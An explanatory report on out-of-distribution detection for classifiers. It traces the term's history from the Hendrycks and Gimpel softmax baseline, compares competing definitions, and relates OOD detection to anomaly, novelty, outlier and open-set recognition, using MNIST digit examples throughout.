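# Out-of-distribution detection: the name, its synonyms and the Hendrycks and Gimpel benchmark protocol

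## What out-of-distribution detection asks of a classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Researchers study it mostly on classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as an image or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. An OOD detector runs beside the classifier and flags inputs whose labels are likely to be unreliable, so the system can withhold the label or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The system should reject the picture instead of labeling it as a dish.

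### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten labels, 0 to 9, and is trained on images of digits with the correct label attached. The usual collection is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If someone gives this classifier a handwritten letter A, none of its labels is right, and it has no label for "not a digit". It returns a digit anyway, perhaps a 4, because it can only pick one of the ten labels. Yang and colleagues trace this to a closed-world assumption, meaning that the designers expected test inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data.

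The arithmetic goes as follows. For each input the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, ten for the digits. The classifier returns the class with the largest $p_k$, and people commonly treat that value as the classifier's confidence.

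Softmax probabilities always sum to one across the ten digits, however badly the input fits them all, because the denominator includes only those digits. Only the differences between logits matter, so subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the output unchanged. The exponential also magnifies those differences. If nine logits are 0, the top probability is about 45% when the tenth is 2, 86% when it is 4, and 94% when it is 5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the high confidence that softmax classifiers often produce, including on OOD inputs, to this fast growth.

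Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST that mislabelled only 1.69% of the test digits, then gave it images that contained no digits. Its top probability averaged 92% on notMNIST, a collection of characters in printed typefaces, 86% on Omniglot's handwritten characters, and 91% on random (Gaussian) noise. Anyone who saw only the output "4, 92%" would have no reason to suspect that the image was a letter, which is what researchers mean when they say a classifier fails silently. Correctly labelled digits tend to get even higher probabilities, and a detector can use that difference, but a single probability is a poor guide to whether an image contains a digit.

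Softmax is only part of the problem. Training rewards a network for telling the listed classes apart, so the network need not learn features that separate those classes from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. In the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits, the dogs largely overlapped with the cats. A detector that measured distances between those features did barely better than chance. Similarly, a digit network might tell a 4 from a 9 by whether the strokes close at the top, a test that also gives a clear result on a letter A.

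Confident errors matter more in medicine than in digit recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a human. They worry that such errors, which leave doctors with no warning that a diagnosis may be wrong, could hold back machine learning in medicine. Automation makes the problem worse because deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so no one sees the confident errors, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same concern in aviation. It studies monitors for a system that finds the runway in images during landing, and lists the European aviation safety agency among the authorities that stress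 the need for OOD monitoring.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A distribution here assigns a probability to each combination of input and label. The training distribution is the one that produced the training data. For MNIST, that is roughly the process by which particular people wrote digits in their own way and someone else scanned and cropped them. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

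Nobody can write down such a distribution for images. Researchers only have samples from it, so the edge of "in-distribution" is blurry. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) say in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training images are indisputably ID. By convention, researchers also count the test images from the same dataset as ID. Both terms describe where an input came from, which its appearance may not reveal. A handwritten capital O and a handwritten zero can be identical images, and no detector that uses only the pixels could separate them.

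An input can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. In a semantic shift, the classes change, so an input may belong to none of the training classes, as when a classifier of handwritten digits is given the letter A. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look or sound different. A typewritten 7 is a covariate shift for the digit classifier because it looks unfamiliar, but its correct label, "7", is still one of the training classes.

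The formal definitions vary slightly. With $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label, Yang and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ while the set of labels stays the same, and semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$. Taken literally, a change in $P(Y)$ would include a test set with unusually many 7s, which a detector isn't meant to flag. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for detection, excludes that case by requiring classes that were absent from the training data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y|X)$, the way labels depend on inputs, and illustrate it with a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. For the letter A, the choice of notation makes no practical difference. The two shifts can also occur together. A letter from notMNIST belongs to a new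 class, but it is also printed, while the digits are handwritten, so a detector that flags it may be responding to the printing rather than to the new class.

Most of the field would say that a detector should not flag a typewritten 7. *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should cope with them, and Yang and colleagues describe detecting semantic shift as the mainstream task. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) falls under that exception. It treats photographs of skin lesions as OOD when they contain ink marks or a colour chart. The lesion is still benign or malignant, so a correct label exists, but the marks degrade the classifier's performance and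 can't be identified from the file's metadata.

Even someone who wants to flag covariate shift has to decide how much is too much. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps and recorded a classifier's accuracy at each one. It fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At the first step the photographs have plainly changed, but the classifier still gets 80% of them right. Whether those photographs count as OOD seems to depend only on what the detector is for.

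### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. One is a detection score $S(x)$, a number computed for each input $x$, with higher values taken to mean in-distribution. The other is a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

The score may come from the softmax output (most simply, the top probability), from the network's internal features, or from a separate model. Someone then has to choose the threshold $\tau$, usually without having seen the out-of-distribution inputs it is meant to detect.

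Such a detector can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a letter or flagging a digit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four digits score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.70, and three letters score 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.90 accepts one letter and flags one digit. Lowering it to 0.65 accepts all the digits but also a second letter. Raising it to 0.98 flags all the letters but also three of the four digits. Every threshold produces some mistakes because the two groups' scores overlap. Moving the threshold can trade one kind of mistake for the other, but reducing both requires a better score.

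False alarms and missed detections rarely do equal harm. If the digits are part of a postcode, a clerk loses a few seconds checking a flagged digit, while an accepted letter may send the parcel to the wrong town. Guérin and colleagues say, in the vocabulary of dependable engineering, that false alarms reduce a system's availability and missed detections reduce its safety. False alarms also add up on ordinary data. A threshold that accepts 95% of digits flags 500 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, all of which are digits.

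### Detection, misclassification detection and generalization

Hendrycks and Gimpel put two questions side by side. One is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The other is whether the classifier will get a particular test example wrong, which they call error and success prediction and which most later authors call misclassification detection. A third aim, generalization, involves no flag: the classifier should simply label shifted inputs correctly. All three are about reliability, and a detector for the first two can even use the same score, so it is easy to slide from one to another. Some cases pull them apart:

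| Input | Label returned | OOD detection (new classes only) | Misclassification detection | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged handwritten 4 | 9 | accept | flag | not at issue |
| Typewritten 7 | 7 | accept | outside the task | success |
| Typewritten 7 | 1 | accept | outside the task | failure |
| Handwritten A | 4 | flag | outside the task | no correct label exists |

A perfect OOD detector accepts the smudged 4, even though the classifier mislabels it, because it is a genuine handwritten digit. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They argue that most OOD papers state their purpose as detecting a classifier's failures, but then grade detectors on an "outlier label" that ignores whether the classifier was right. Guérin and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers should judge a safety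 monitor by the errors it catches instead of by the OOD label.

The disagreement partly disappears for new classes, since any label the classifier could give an A is wrong. A measure that does not depend on the classifier also has advantages. Jaeger and colleagues themselves note that when errors are the target, the test set differs for each classifier, and a method that makes a classifier worse can score better by adding errors that are easy to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel also wanted OOD detection for its own sake. In one of their speech experiments, added background noise barely hurt the network (its error rate was 29.69% on the ordinary test set and averaged 30.43% on the distorted examples), but they still thought it could matter in practice to know that the input had changed. That seems right for an operator who wants to know that a microphone is failing before the errors begin. It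 is less convincing as a safety argument, because a system can pass every such check and still get the smudged 4 wrong.

A classifier that gets better at detecting OOD inputs does not reliably get better at detecting its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix copy was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD but worse at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct predictions on the photographs. They propose using two scores with separate thresholds, the first for deciding whether the input is ID and the second for deciding whether to trust the label. Shin and Kim similarly report that OOD detectors based on feature distances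 are consistently worse than the top softmax probability at finding misclassified ID inputs.

Part of the explanation is that "unsure" can mean two things. Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input is ID. For a digit classifier, a smudged digit halfway between 4 and 9 produces a lot of uncertainty about the label even though it is ID, while a letter can produce very little if the classifier confidently assigns it to one class.

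Generalization can work against detection. The more similarly a network treats typewritten and handwritten 7s, the harder it is to tell from its output which kind it received. Training for detection can also hurt generalization. Li, Lu and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give all classes equal probabilities on them. Detection of new classes improved on most of their test sets, but accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift dropped by more than 10%. For the digit classifier, that would mean catching more letters but misreading more typewritten 7s.

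## How the problem got its name and its definition

Yang and colleagues trace research on OOD detection to the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and they write that the term first emerged in 2017. The task actually got its name a few months earlier. Researchers were already using the phrase "out-of-distribution examples" in 2010, but they were making such examples by the million rather than trying to keep them out.

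### Out-of-distribution examples as a training aid

Bastien, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal asked in *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) whether a network reads clean characters better after training on material unlike the characters in its test. They used two kinds of such material, which they called "out-of-distribution examples".

One kind was distorted characters. The group started from a collection of 814,255 handwritten digits and letters and added computer fonts, captchas and scanned print. They wrote a program that slanted, stretched, blurred and scratched the images, with a single setting for severity. It produced training sets of nearly 82 million images each. The other kind was characters from classes that were not in the test. The group trained a network on all 62 digits and letters, then tested it on the digits alone,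 or on the letters of one case. In both experiments a deep network gained more from the extra material than a network with one hidden layer. The same seventeen people published the work at a conference the next year as *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Bengio, Bastien and colleagues, 2011), with the phrase now in the title.

For the digit classifier described earlier, a handwritten A is an input to flag, whereas in the Montreal work it was a training example that might help the network read digits. Bastien and colleagues also defined "out" relative to the target distribution, the one on which they meant to test the network, so a training example could be out-of-distribution. OOD detection defines it relative to the training distribution, which makes an out-of-distribution training example close to a contradiction.

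The breadth of the Montreal group's phrase did carry over. They used it for both distorted characters and characters of other classes, so it already covered both covariate shift and semantic shift.

### From failures to inputs

By 2016 the phrase had come to describe data that a model meets in use and that its designers did not plan for. Hendrycks and Gimpel take part of their motivation from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda on accidents in AI systems that appeared in June of that year. The agenda covers systems that learn from one distribution and then run on another. It calls for such a system to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. A passage on how to respond when out-of-distribution suggests asking a human for information, though in urgent cases the system may have to fall back on cautious behaviour. The passage also mentions methods for "detecting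 out-of-distribution failures of a model".

That is very close to the modern name, but it refers to detecting a failure. One approach in the agenda estimates a model's error rate over a whole unlabelled test set, without sorting the individual inputs. If the test data looked nothing like the training data, the method would only have to report that the error rate is probably high. A post office that used it on its digit reader might learn that something had gone wrong this week, but not which images were letters.

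Researchers may also have applied the phrase to individual test inputs shortly before the baseline paper. *[Bayesian Learning] Model uncertainty* (2019), a blog post, describes a website that identifies dog breeds from users' photographs. It uses "out of distribution test data" for a photograph of a cat uploaded to the site, a case like that of the letter A given to a digit classifier. The post gives no source, but the passage seems to come from the doctoral thesis of Yarin Gal, a researcher on uncertainty in neural networks. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, dates the thesis to September 2016, about a month before Hendrycks and Gimpel released their first version. If the attribution is right, the modern sense of the phrase was in use before their paper.

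### How the baseline paper changed its wording

The first version of the baseline paper, dated 7 October 2016, has "out-of-distribution examples" in its title, but Hendrycks and Gimpel call the task "abnormality and normality detection" in their formal statement of the problem.

In the rest of the October 2016 version, they write "abnormal" in some places and "out-of-sample" in others. They also use the modern name, "out-of-distribution detection", though not yet as the official name of the task. It appears when they promise standard ways of supplying the test examples and again when they turn to part-of-speech tagging and speech.

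By the third version of the Hendrycks and Gimpel paper, the problem statement uses the name "in- and out-of-distribution detection". That version also includes thanks to the paper's reviewers and adds recordings of Chinese speech to the out-of-distribution tests, so the renaming was part of a broader revision after the first release. The older word remains in the heading of a later section, "Abnormality Detection with Auxiliary Decoders". The change isn't visible from the abstract alone, because the abstract in the 2017 conference record matches that of the first version and does not mention abnormality.

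The survey's date of 2017 is probably the year of that conference. It is correct for the published paper, but the preprint used the name in autumn 2016.

The word "abnormality" fits part of what Hendrycks and Gimpel built. Besides the softmax baseline, they trained an abnormality module to tell normal inputs from abnormal ones. For their digit classifier, they made the abnormal examples by blurring, rotating or adding noise to training images. The Montreal group had applied much the same distortions to characters six years earlier, but their aim was a network that could read damaged characters rather than a component that would flag them. "Abnormal" describes a blurred 4 better than any name that implies a new class, because the image still shows a 4.

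In June 2017 a second group adopted the newer name. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". Their title is close to that of the baseline paper but leaves out misclassified examples, as does the paper itself. They agree that a system should also label in-distribution images correctly, but they leave that to the existing classifier, which labels the images the detector accepts and is not modified. They also followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's way of choosing test data and reported their results as improvements on "the baseline". Other researchers could now join in easily because the problem had a name, a test and a baseline score to improve on.

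Other names for the problem stayed in use, even by Hendrycks, who had helped to introduce "out-of-distribution detection". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes outlier exposure, a training method that uses unrelated images. Its abstract mixes terms from the two traditions, contrasting "anomalous" examples with "in-distribution" ones.

### Three definitions

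Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is the broadest definition in use, because it covers any change in the process that produced the data, including new classes, a new camera, a new writing style or a noisy room. Some of their out-of-distribution examples still had correct answers among the system's possible outputs. They trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on reviews of other products. They also added background noise to recorded speech, which a human listener could still hear clearly.

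Yang and colleagues begin from similar words but add that the meaning of "distribution" must suit the application. For most machine-learning tasks, they say, it should mean the distribution of labels. They write the condition as

$$P(Y) \neq P'(Y),$$

where $P(Y)$ gives the frequency of each label in the training distribution and $P'(Y)$ gives the frequencies in the distribution that produced the test input. They also require that the detector leave the accuracy of the classifier on familiar classes intact. Product reviews and noisy speech drop out under this definition, while the letter A stays in.

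The formula is looser than the words around it. Besides the surplus of 7s mentioned earlier, it lets in a whole pile of mail in which half the characters are digits and half are letters, even though every digit in the pile is in-distribution. The accompanying text is stricter: OOD samples should share no labels with the training data. With $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of training labels, the requirement for a single input with true label $y$ is

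$$y \notin \mathcal{Y}.$$

This version seems to be the one most people have in mind. It applies to one input at a time, and the class frequencies no longer matter. It assumes that every input has a true label, but random noise has none. Counting noise as OOD therefore means treating "no label" as "a label outside the list", a small stretch that nobody seems to object to.

Yang and colleagues also offer a definition based on generalization, in which a detector should find the inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a model can generalize to an input is a matter of fact, and it varies from one model to the next. If one digit classifier reads typewritten 7s and another doesn't, the same typewritten 7 is in-distribution for the first and out-of-distribution for the second. On either of the other definitions, the 7 would have the same status for both classifiers,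 provided they had the same training data. The people who deploy a model decide what it "does not want" to generalize to. Yang and colleagues give the example of game-playing programs that their designers never meant to move to another environment. For these programs, and for the medical classifiers mentioned earlier, they go back to the distribution of inputs and use $P(X) \neq P'(X)$ as the condition.

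The table shows how some cases are classified under each definition. The middle column uses the strict reading, in which the true label must not be one of the training labels.

| Input | Different distribution | Different labels | Cannot or does not want to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten A, digit classifier | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Random noise, digit classifier | OOD | OOD, if "no label" counts | OOD |
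| Typewritten 7, digit classifier | OOD | ID | depends on the classifier and its purpose |
| Product review, classifier of film reviews | OOD | ID | depends on the classifier and its purpose |
| Scan from a new machine, medical model restricted to the old one | OOD | ID | OOD |
| Smudged handwritten 4 that the classifier misreads | ID | ID | unclear |

The definition in the last column is the most useful to someone building a system, because it depends on whether the output should be trusted. It is also the hardest to test, because there is no clear point at which a model "cannot" generalize, as the gradually brightened photographs of Guérin and colleagues showed. The classifier also fails on the smudged 4, so one could say that it cannot generalize to that image, and the definition would then start to include misclassification detection. Yang and colleagues presumably don't intend this,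 since they refer throughout to samples from a different distribution. The definition in the middle column is much easier to use for labeling a test set, because a list of class names is enough to check for overlap.

### Why one image does not belong to one distribution

Liang and colleagues defined the problem mathematically. They call the training distribution $P_X$ and the other distribution $Q_X$, both over the same space of possible inputs. A hidden variable $Z$ determines the source of the input $X$, which comes from $P_X$ if $Z = 0$ and from $Q_X$ if $Z = 1$. The detector $g$ receives $X$ but not $Z$, and should predict $Z$ with the smallest possible probability of error, $\mathbb{P}(g(X) \neq Z)$.

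In this setup "out-of-distribution" is a fact about $Z$, the history of the input. Two identical images can have different values of $Z$. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the two distributions, which say how readily each produces the input $x$, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from $Q_X$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular $x$ is out-of-distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z = 1 \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1 - \pi)\, p(x)}$$

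The best possible detector flags $x$ when this exceeds one half. Wherever both densities are above zero, the answer lies strictly between 0 and 1, and even the best detector will sometimes be wrong. With that detector, the total probability of error is

$$\int \min\{(1 - \pi)\, p(x),\; \pi\, q(x)\}\, dx,$$

which is zero only if the two distributions never produce the same inputs.

A handwritten zero and a capital O can look identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in every 1,000 handwritten digits and 3 in every 1,000 handwritten letters are exactly the same plain loop. If digits and letters arrive equally often, the loop has a 60% probability of being a letter, so the best detector flags it and is wrong 40% of the time. If only one character in a hundred is a letter, the probability drops to about 1.5%, and the best detector accepts the same loop. The right decision depends on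 how common letters are, and also on which letters they are, because a source with fewer round Os would have a smaller $q(x)$.

In a benchmark, the experimenter chooses both $Q_X$ and $\pi$. Liang and colleagues, for example, assume that in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are equally likely when they compute their detection error. Someone building a digit reader for a post office has samples from $P_X$ but doesn't know what other inputs will appear or how often, so the formula shows what an ideal detector would need but not how to build one.

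Overlap is more common than the loop suggests. Liang and colleagues' tests include uniform noise, in which every colour value of every pixel is drawn independently between 0 and 1. This source gives every possible image the same density, so strictly speaking it could produce any image, including each photograph in the training set. This does no harm in practice, because the source almost never produces an image that looks like a photograph.

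The overlap can be large with language. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech, then tried to tell newspaper words from words in tweets and blogs. They measured success by the probability that a random newspaper word gets a higher score than a random word from the other source, where 50% is chance. The result was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, which they attributed to blogs being closer in style to newspapers. A different score might have separated the sources better, but an ordinary "the" in an ordinary sentence could appear in either one, and no score computed from the word and its context could show which it came from.

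Defining OOD by labels removes some of this trouble. A detector no longer has to separate blog words from newspaper words if they take the same parts of speech, or typewritten 7s from handwritten ones. The loop is still a problem because its true label is "zero" or "O" depending on what the writer meant. For each piece of paper, $y \notin \mathcal{Y}$ is either true or false, but the image alone doesn't determine which.

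## Anomaly, novelty, outlier and open-set detection: what the other names mean

Statisticians were looking for odd measurements, and engineers were building machines that rejected unclear characters, long before anyone called an input out-of-distribution. Those older problems have their own names, benchmarks and survey papers. Someone who wants to detect when a digit classifier is given the letter A will therefore find relevant work under half a dozen names, and the methods are often much the same.

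### Where the names come from

The oldest name is outlier detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the 19th century. In 1969 the statistician Frank Grubbs described an outlier as an observation that seems to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that this definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as "marked".

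Grubbs had an answer for simple cases. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes his test as a search for one outlier in a single column of numbers that roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The test takes the largest distance from the mean $\bar{x}$ and divides it by the standard deviation $s$:

$$G = \frac{\max_i |x_i - \bar{x}|}{s}$$

Suppose ten handwritten digits are 10, 11, 10, 12, 11, 10, 11, 12, 10 and 23 millimetres tall. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 3.94, so the tallest digit is $G = 11/3.94 \approx 2.79$ standard deviations above the mean. The usual 5% cutoff for ten values is 2.29, so it counts as an outlier. It also raises the mean and standard deviation used to test it. The other nine digits have a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which would put 23 almost 15 standard deviations away. An outlier detector has to work with data that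 may already include outliers, because no clean sample has been set aside beforehand.

Hawkins (1980) gave the definition that later writers quote most often. He called an observation an outlier if it differs so much from the others that one suspects it was "generated by a different mechanism". His definition concerns where the observation came from, whereas Grubbs only described how it compares with the rest. Knorr (1997) adopted Hawkins's definition for data mining, where the true distribution is almost always unknown and fitting a standard one takes a lot of computation.

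In 1994 Christopher Bishop used the name "novelty detection" for checking whether a trained neural network's outputs could still be relied on in routine use. He applied it to monitoring oil pipelines. He estimated how dense the training data was in each region of the input space and treated inputs from low-density regions as novel. Of all the older problems, novelty detection is probably the closest in purpose to OOD detection.

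In one-class classification, a program learns from examples of a single class and has to recognize everything else as foreign. Moya and Hush used the term in 1996 for networks that draw a closed boundary around a class. An ordinary classifier only needs boundaries between classes, so a digit classifier's region for "4" can extend indefinitely into areas that contain no digits.

Anomaly detection developed around applications such as detecting bank fraud, network intrusions and machinery faults. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) credit a prominent 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues with categorizing the field's methods and identifying their unstated assumptions about anomalies. The classic literature also distinguishes three types of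 anomaly. A point anomaly is odd by itself, such as one fraudulent insurance claim. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting, such as a bicycle travelling at 120 km/h, a normal speed for a car. A collective anomaly is a group that is odd as a whole although each member looks ordinary, such as a rapid series of expensive card payments. A detector that scores one image at a time can only find point anomalies, and Yang and colleagues leave the other two types out of their comparison with OOD detection.

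Open-set recognition is the youngest of these fields. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with formalizing it in 2013. The task is to correctly label inputs from the training classes and detect inputs from classes absent in training. Researchers in the field call the training classes "known known classes" and the absent ones "unknown unknown classes", terms that *OpenOOD* (2022) also uses.

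Dialogue systems face the same problem when users make requests the system cannot handle. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant trained on a limited list of intents, meaning the things a user might want done, whose users ask for anything at all. Researchers call a request outside that list "out-of-domain" or "out-of-scope". "Out-of-domain" is confusing because it has the same initials as "out-of-distribution", and because "domain shift" usually refers to a change of style or source that leaves the labels unchanged, which is how Lang and colleagues use the term. For a banking assistant, a request for a recipe belongs to a new class, while a familiar request in slang is an example of domain shift.

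### The reject option

A further ancestor comes from character recognition itself. In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked out when a reading machine should refuse to answer. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a refusal cost $d$. If the most likely class has probability $p_{\max}$, then giving that label has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$, so the machine should refuse whenever

$$p_{\max} < 1 - d.$$

If sending a character to a clerk costs a tenth as much as misreading it, the machine should refuse any character when the probability of its best guess is below 90%. This rule already has the form of a detector that compares the top softmax probability with a threshold.

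The rule depends on the machine's probabilities, which assume that the character belongs to one of its classes. A smudged digit with a top probability of 55% correctly goes to the clerk, but the machine reads a printed letter with a top probability of 92% as a digit. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the modern version, selective classification, separate from OOD detection because it deals with uncertainty inside the training distribution. In this report's terms, it is closely related to misclassification detection.

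### Four distinctions and one set of digits

Yang and colleagues tried to put the names in order. They compare anomaly, novelty, outlier, open-set and OOD detection on four points.

One difference between these tasks is the kind of shift they detect. Anomaly detection can be "sensory", meaning it detects covariate shift, or "semantic", meaning it detects other classes. Factory inspection is sensory because a scratched part still belongs to the same class. Novelty detection, open-set recognition and most OOD detection detect new classes, while an outlier may show either kind of shift.

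The training data may also contain one class or several. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group, even if it includes different kinds of things. Yang and colleagues give the example of a detector for anything that is not a hot dog, which does not need to distinguish French hot dogs from American ones. Novelty detection has a one-class and a multi-class version. Open-set recognition and OOD detection normally start from several labelled classes.

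The tasks also differ in whether the system must label the familiar inputs. Open-set recognition and OOD detection require this, but anomaly and novelty detection don't. Yang and colleagues note an exception for OOD methods that estimate the density of the data, since these can work without a classifier.

Their last distinction is between transductive and inductive tasks. Outlier detection is transductive, meaning that all the observations are available at the start. The "in-distribution" is whatever the majority looks like. In the other four tasks, which are inductive, the program learns from training data and then judges inputs it has not seen.

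MNIST digits can illustrate all of these. Yang and colleagues suggest most of the splits below. The scratched 4s are an added example, and the last row follows Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of digits against letters.

| Name | Training data | Data to judge | Required output | Status of a clean handwritten 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | none set aside | a pile of 4s with a few other digits mixed in | the odd ones out | outlier |
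| Sensory anomaly detection | clean 4s | clean and scratched 4s | normal or anomalous | not part of the test |
| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | 4s | all ten digits | normal or not | anomaly, or novelty |
| Multi-class novelty detection | digits 0 to 5 | all ten digits | known or novel | novelty |
| Open-set recognition | digits 0 to 5, with labels | all ten digits | one of six labels, or "unknown" | unknown |
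| OOD detection | digits 0 to 9, with labels | digits and letters | one of ten labels, or a flag | in-distribution |

The 7 is the same in every row, but its status depends on what the experimenter left out of the training data. In the last row, a detector would be wrong to flag it.

The splits also differ in how common the odd inputs are. A dataset for outlier detection might contain one stray digit per hundred images. In the one-class test, which researchers repeat with each digit as the normal class, about 9,000 of MNIST's 10,000 test images count as anomalies. This proportion is convenient for measurement but unusual for a field that mostly looks for rare events such as fraud and machine faults.

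Multi-class novelty detection and open-set recognition can use exactly the same images, but they require different outputs. A novelty detector only has to accept a 4, while an open-set system must also classify it as a 4. *OpenOOD* uses this division of MNIST into six known digits and four withheld ones, and averages the results over five choices of the six. The averaging is needed because the choice affects how hard the test is. For example, withholding the 9s from a network that has learned the 4s is presumably harder than withholding the 0s.

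Open-set recognition and OOD detection give the same answers on all four points. Yang and colleagues conclude that they address the same problem and list three differences of practice:

- Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset, whereas OOD researchers take whole other datasets as the unfamiliar data.
- Open-set recognition discourages the use of extra training data, because its founders wanted a theoretical bound on the risk of accepting unknown inputs. OOD researchers may train on unrelated images, as in outlier exposure.
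- OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks, for instance classifiers that give one image several labels.

The difference in datasets is only a convention. CIFAR+10, a standard open-set test, trains a network on four classes from the CIFAR-10 photographs and takes its ten unknown classes from a second collection, CIFAR-100. If the known classes are airplane, automobile, ship and truck and the unknown ones include bee and baby, Vaze and colleagues doubt that one can tell whether the network is detecting a new kind of object or only a change in how the pictures look.

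### The taxonomies disagree

Other surveys define these terms differently. Ruff and colleagues report that "some works" distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the normal distribution consists of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from another distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an uncommon sample from the normal distribution. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the normal distribution has changed.

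Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction and call all three anomalies. Hojjati and colleagues adopt the distinction as their working terminology, credit it to Ruff and colleagues, and replace the cats with horses. In their version, a zebra is the anomaly and a Falabella, a very small horse, is the outlier. Their readers could easily mistake these definitions for a settled convention that Ruff and colleagues had proposed.

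They also clash with the classic definition of an outlier. Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation that raises the suspicion that a different mechanism produced it, which would be an anomaly in the cat example. Under the newer definition, an outlier is a rare result of the ordinary mechanism.

| | Distinction reported by Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Salehi and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
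|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | sample from another distribution | departure from a predefined normality, in appearance or in class | deviates from the majority; the training data may contain some too | mainly a perceptual deviation; training uses only normal samples |
| Novelty | sample from a new region of a changing normal distribution | belongs to no training category | deviates from training data that are known to be clean | a new pattern in a familiar context |
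| Outlier | rare sample of the normal distribution | differs markedly from the rest of a given set | the same as an anomaly | deviates from the majority of a given set |

The contradictions are easiest to see in the row for anomalies. Salehi and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection by its unfiltered training data, whereas Lu and colleagues say that it typically uses only normal samples. Ruff and colleagues' standard example of an anomaly is a dog among cats, which would be an unusual choice for Lu and colleagues. A 7 with a bar through its stem is an outlier under the reported distinction if hardly anyone in the collection writes it that way. An OOD detector that looks for new classes should accept it, because it is a 7.

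Yang and colleagues list "open category detection" as another name for open-set recognition, but Hojjati and colleagues list it as another name for OOD detection. These uses conflict only if the two tasks differ, and some researchers think they do. Vaze and colleagues say that OOD detection covers every kind of distribution shift and open-set recognition only new classes. Lu and colleagues restrict open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, separate the tasks most sharply, assigning semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection, even though most OOD research looks for new classes.

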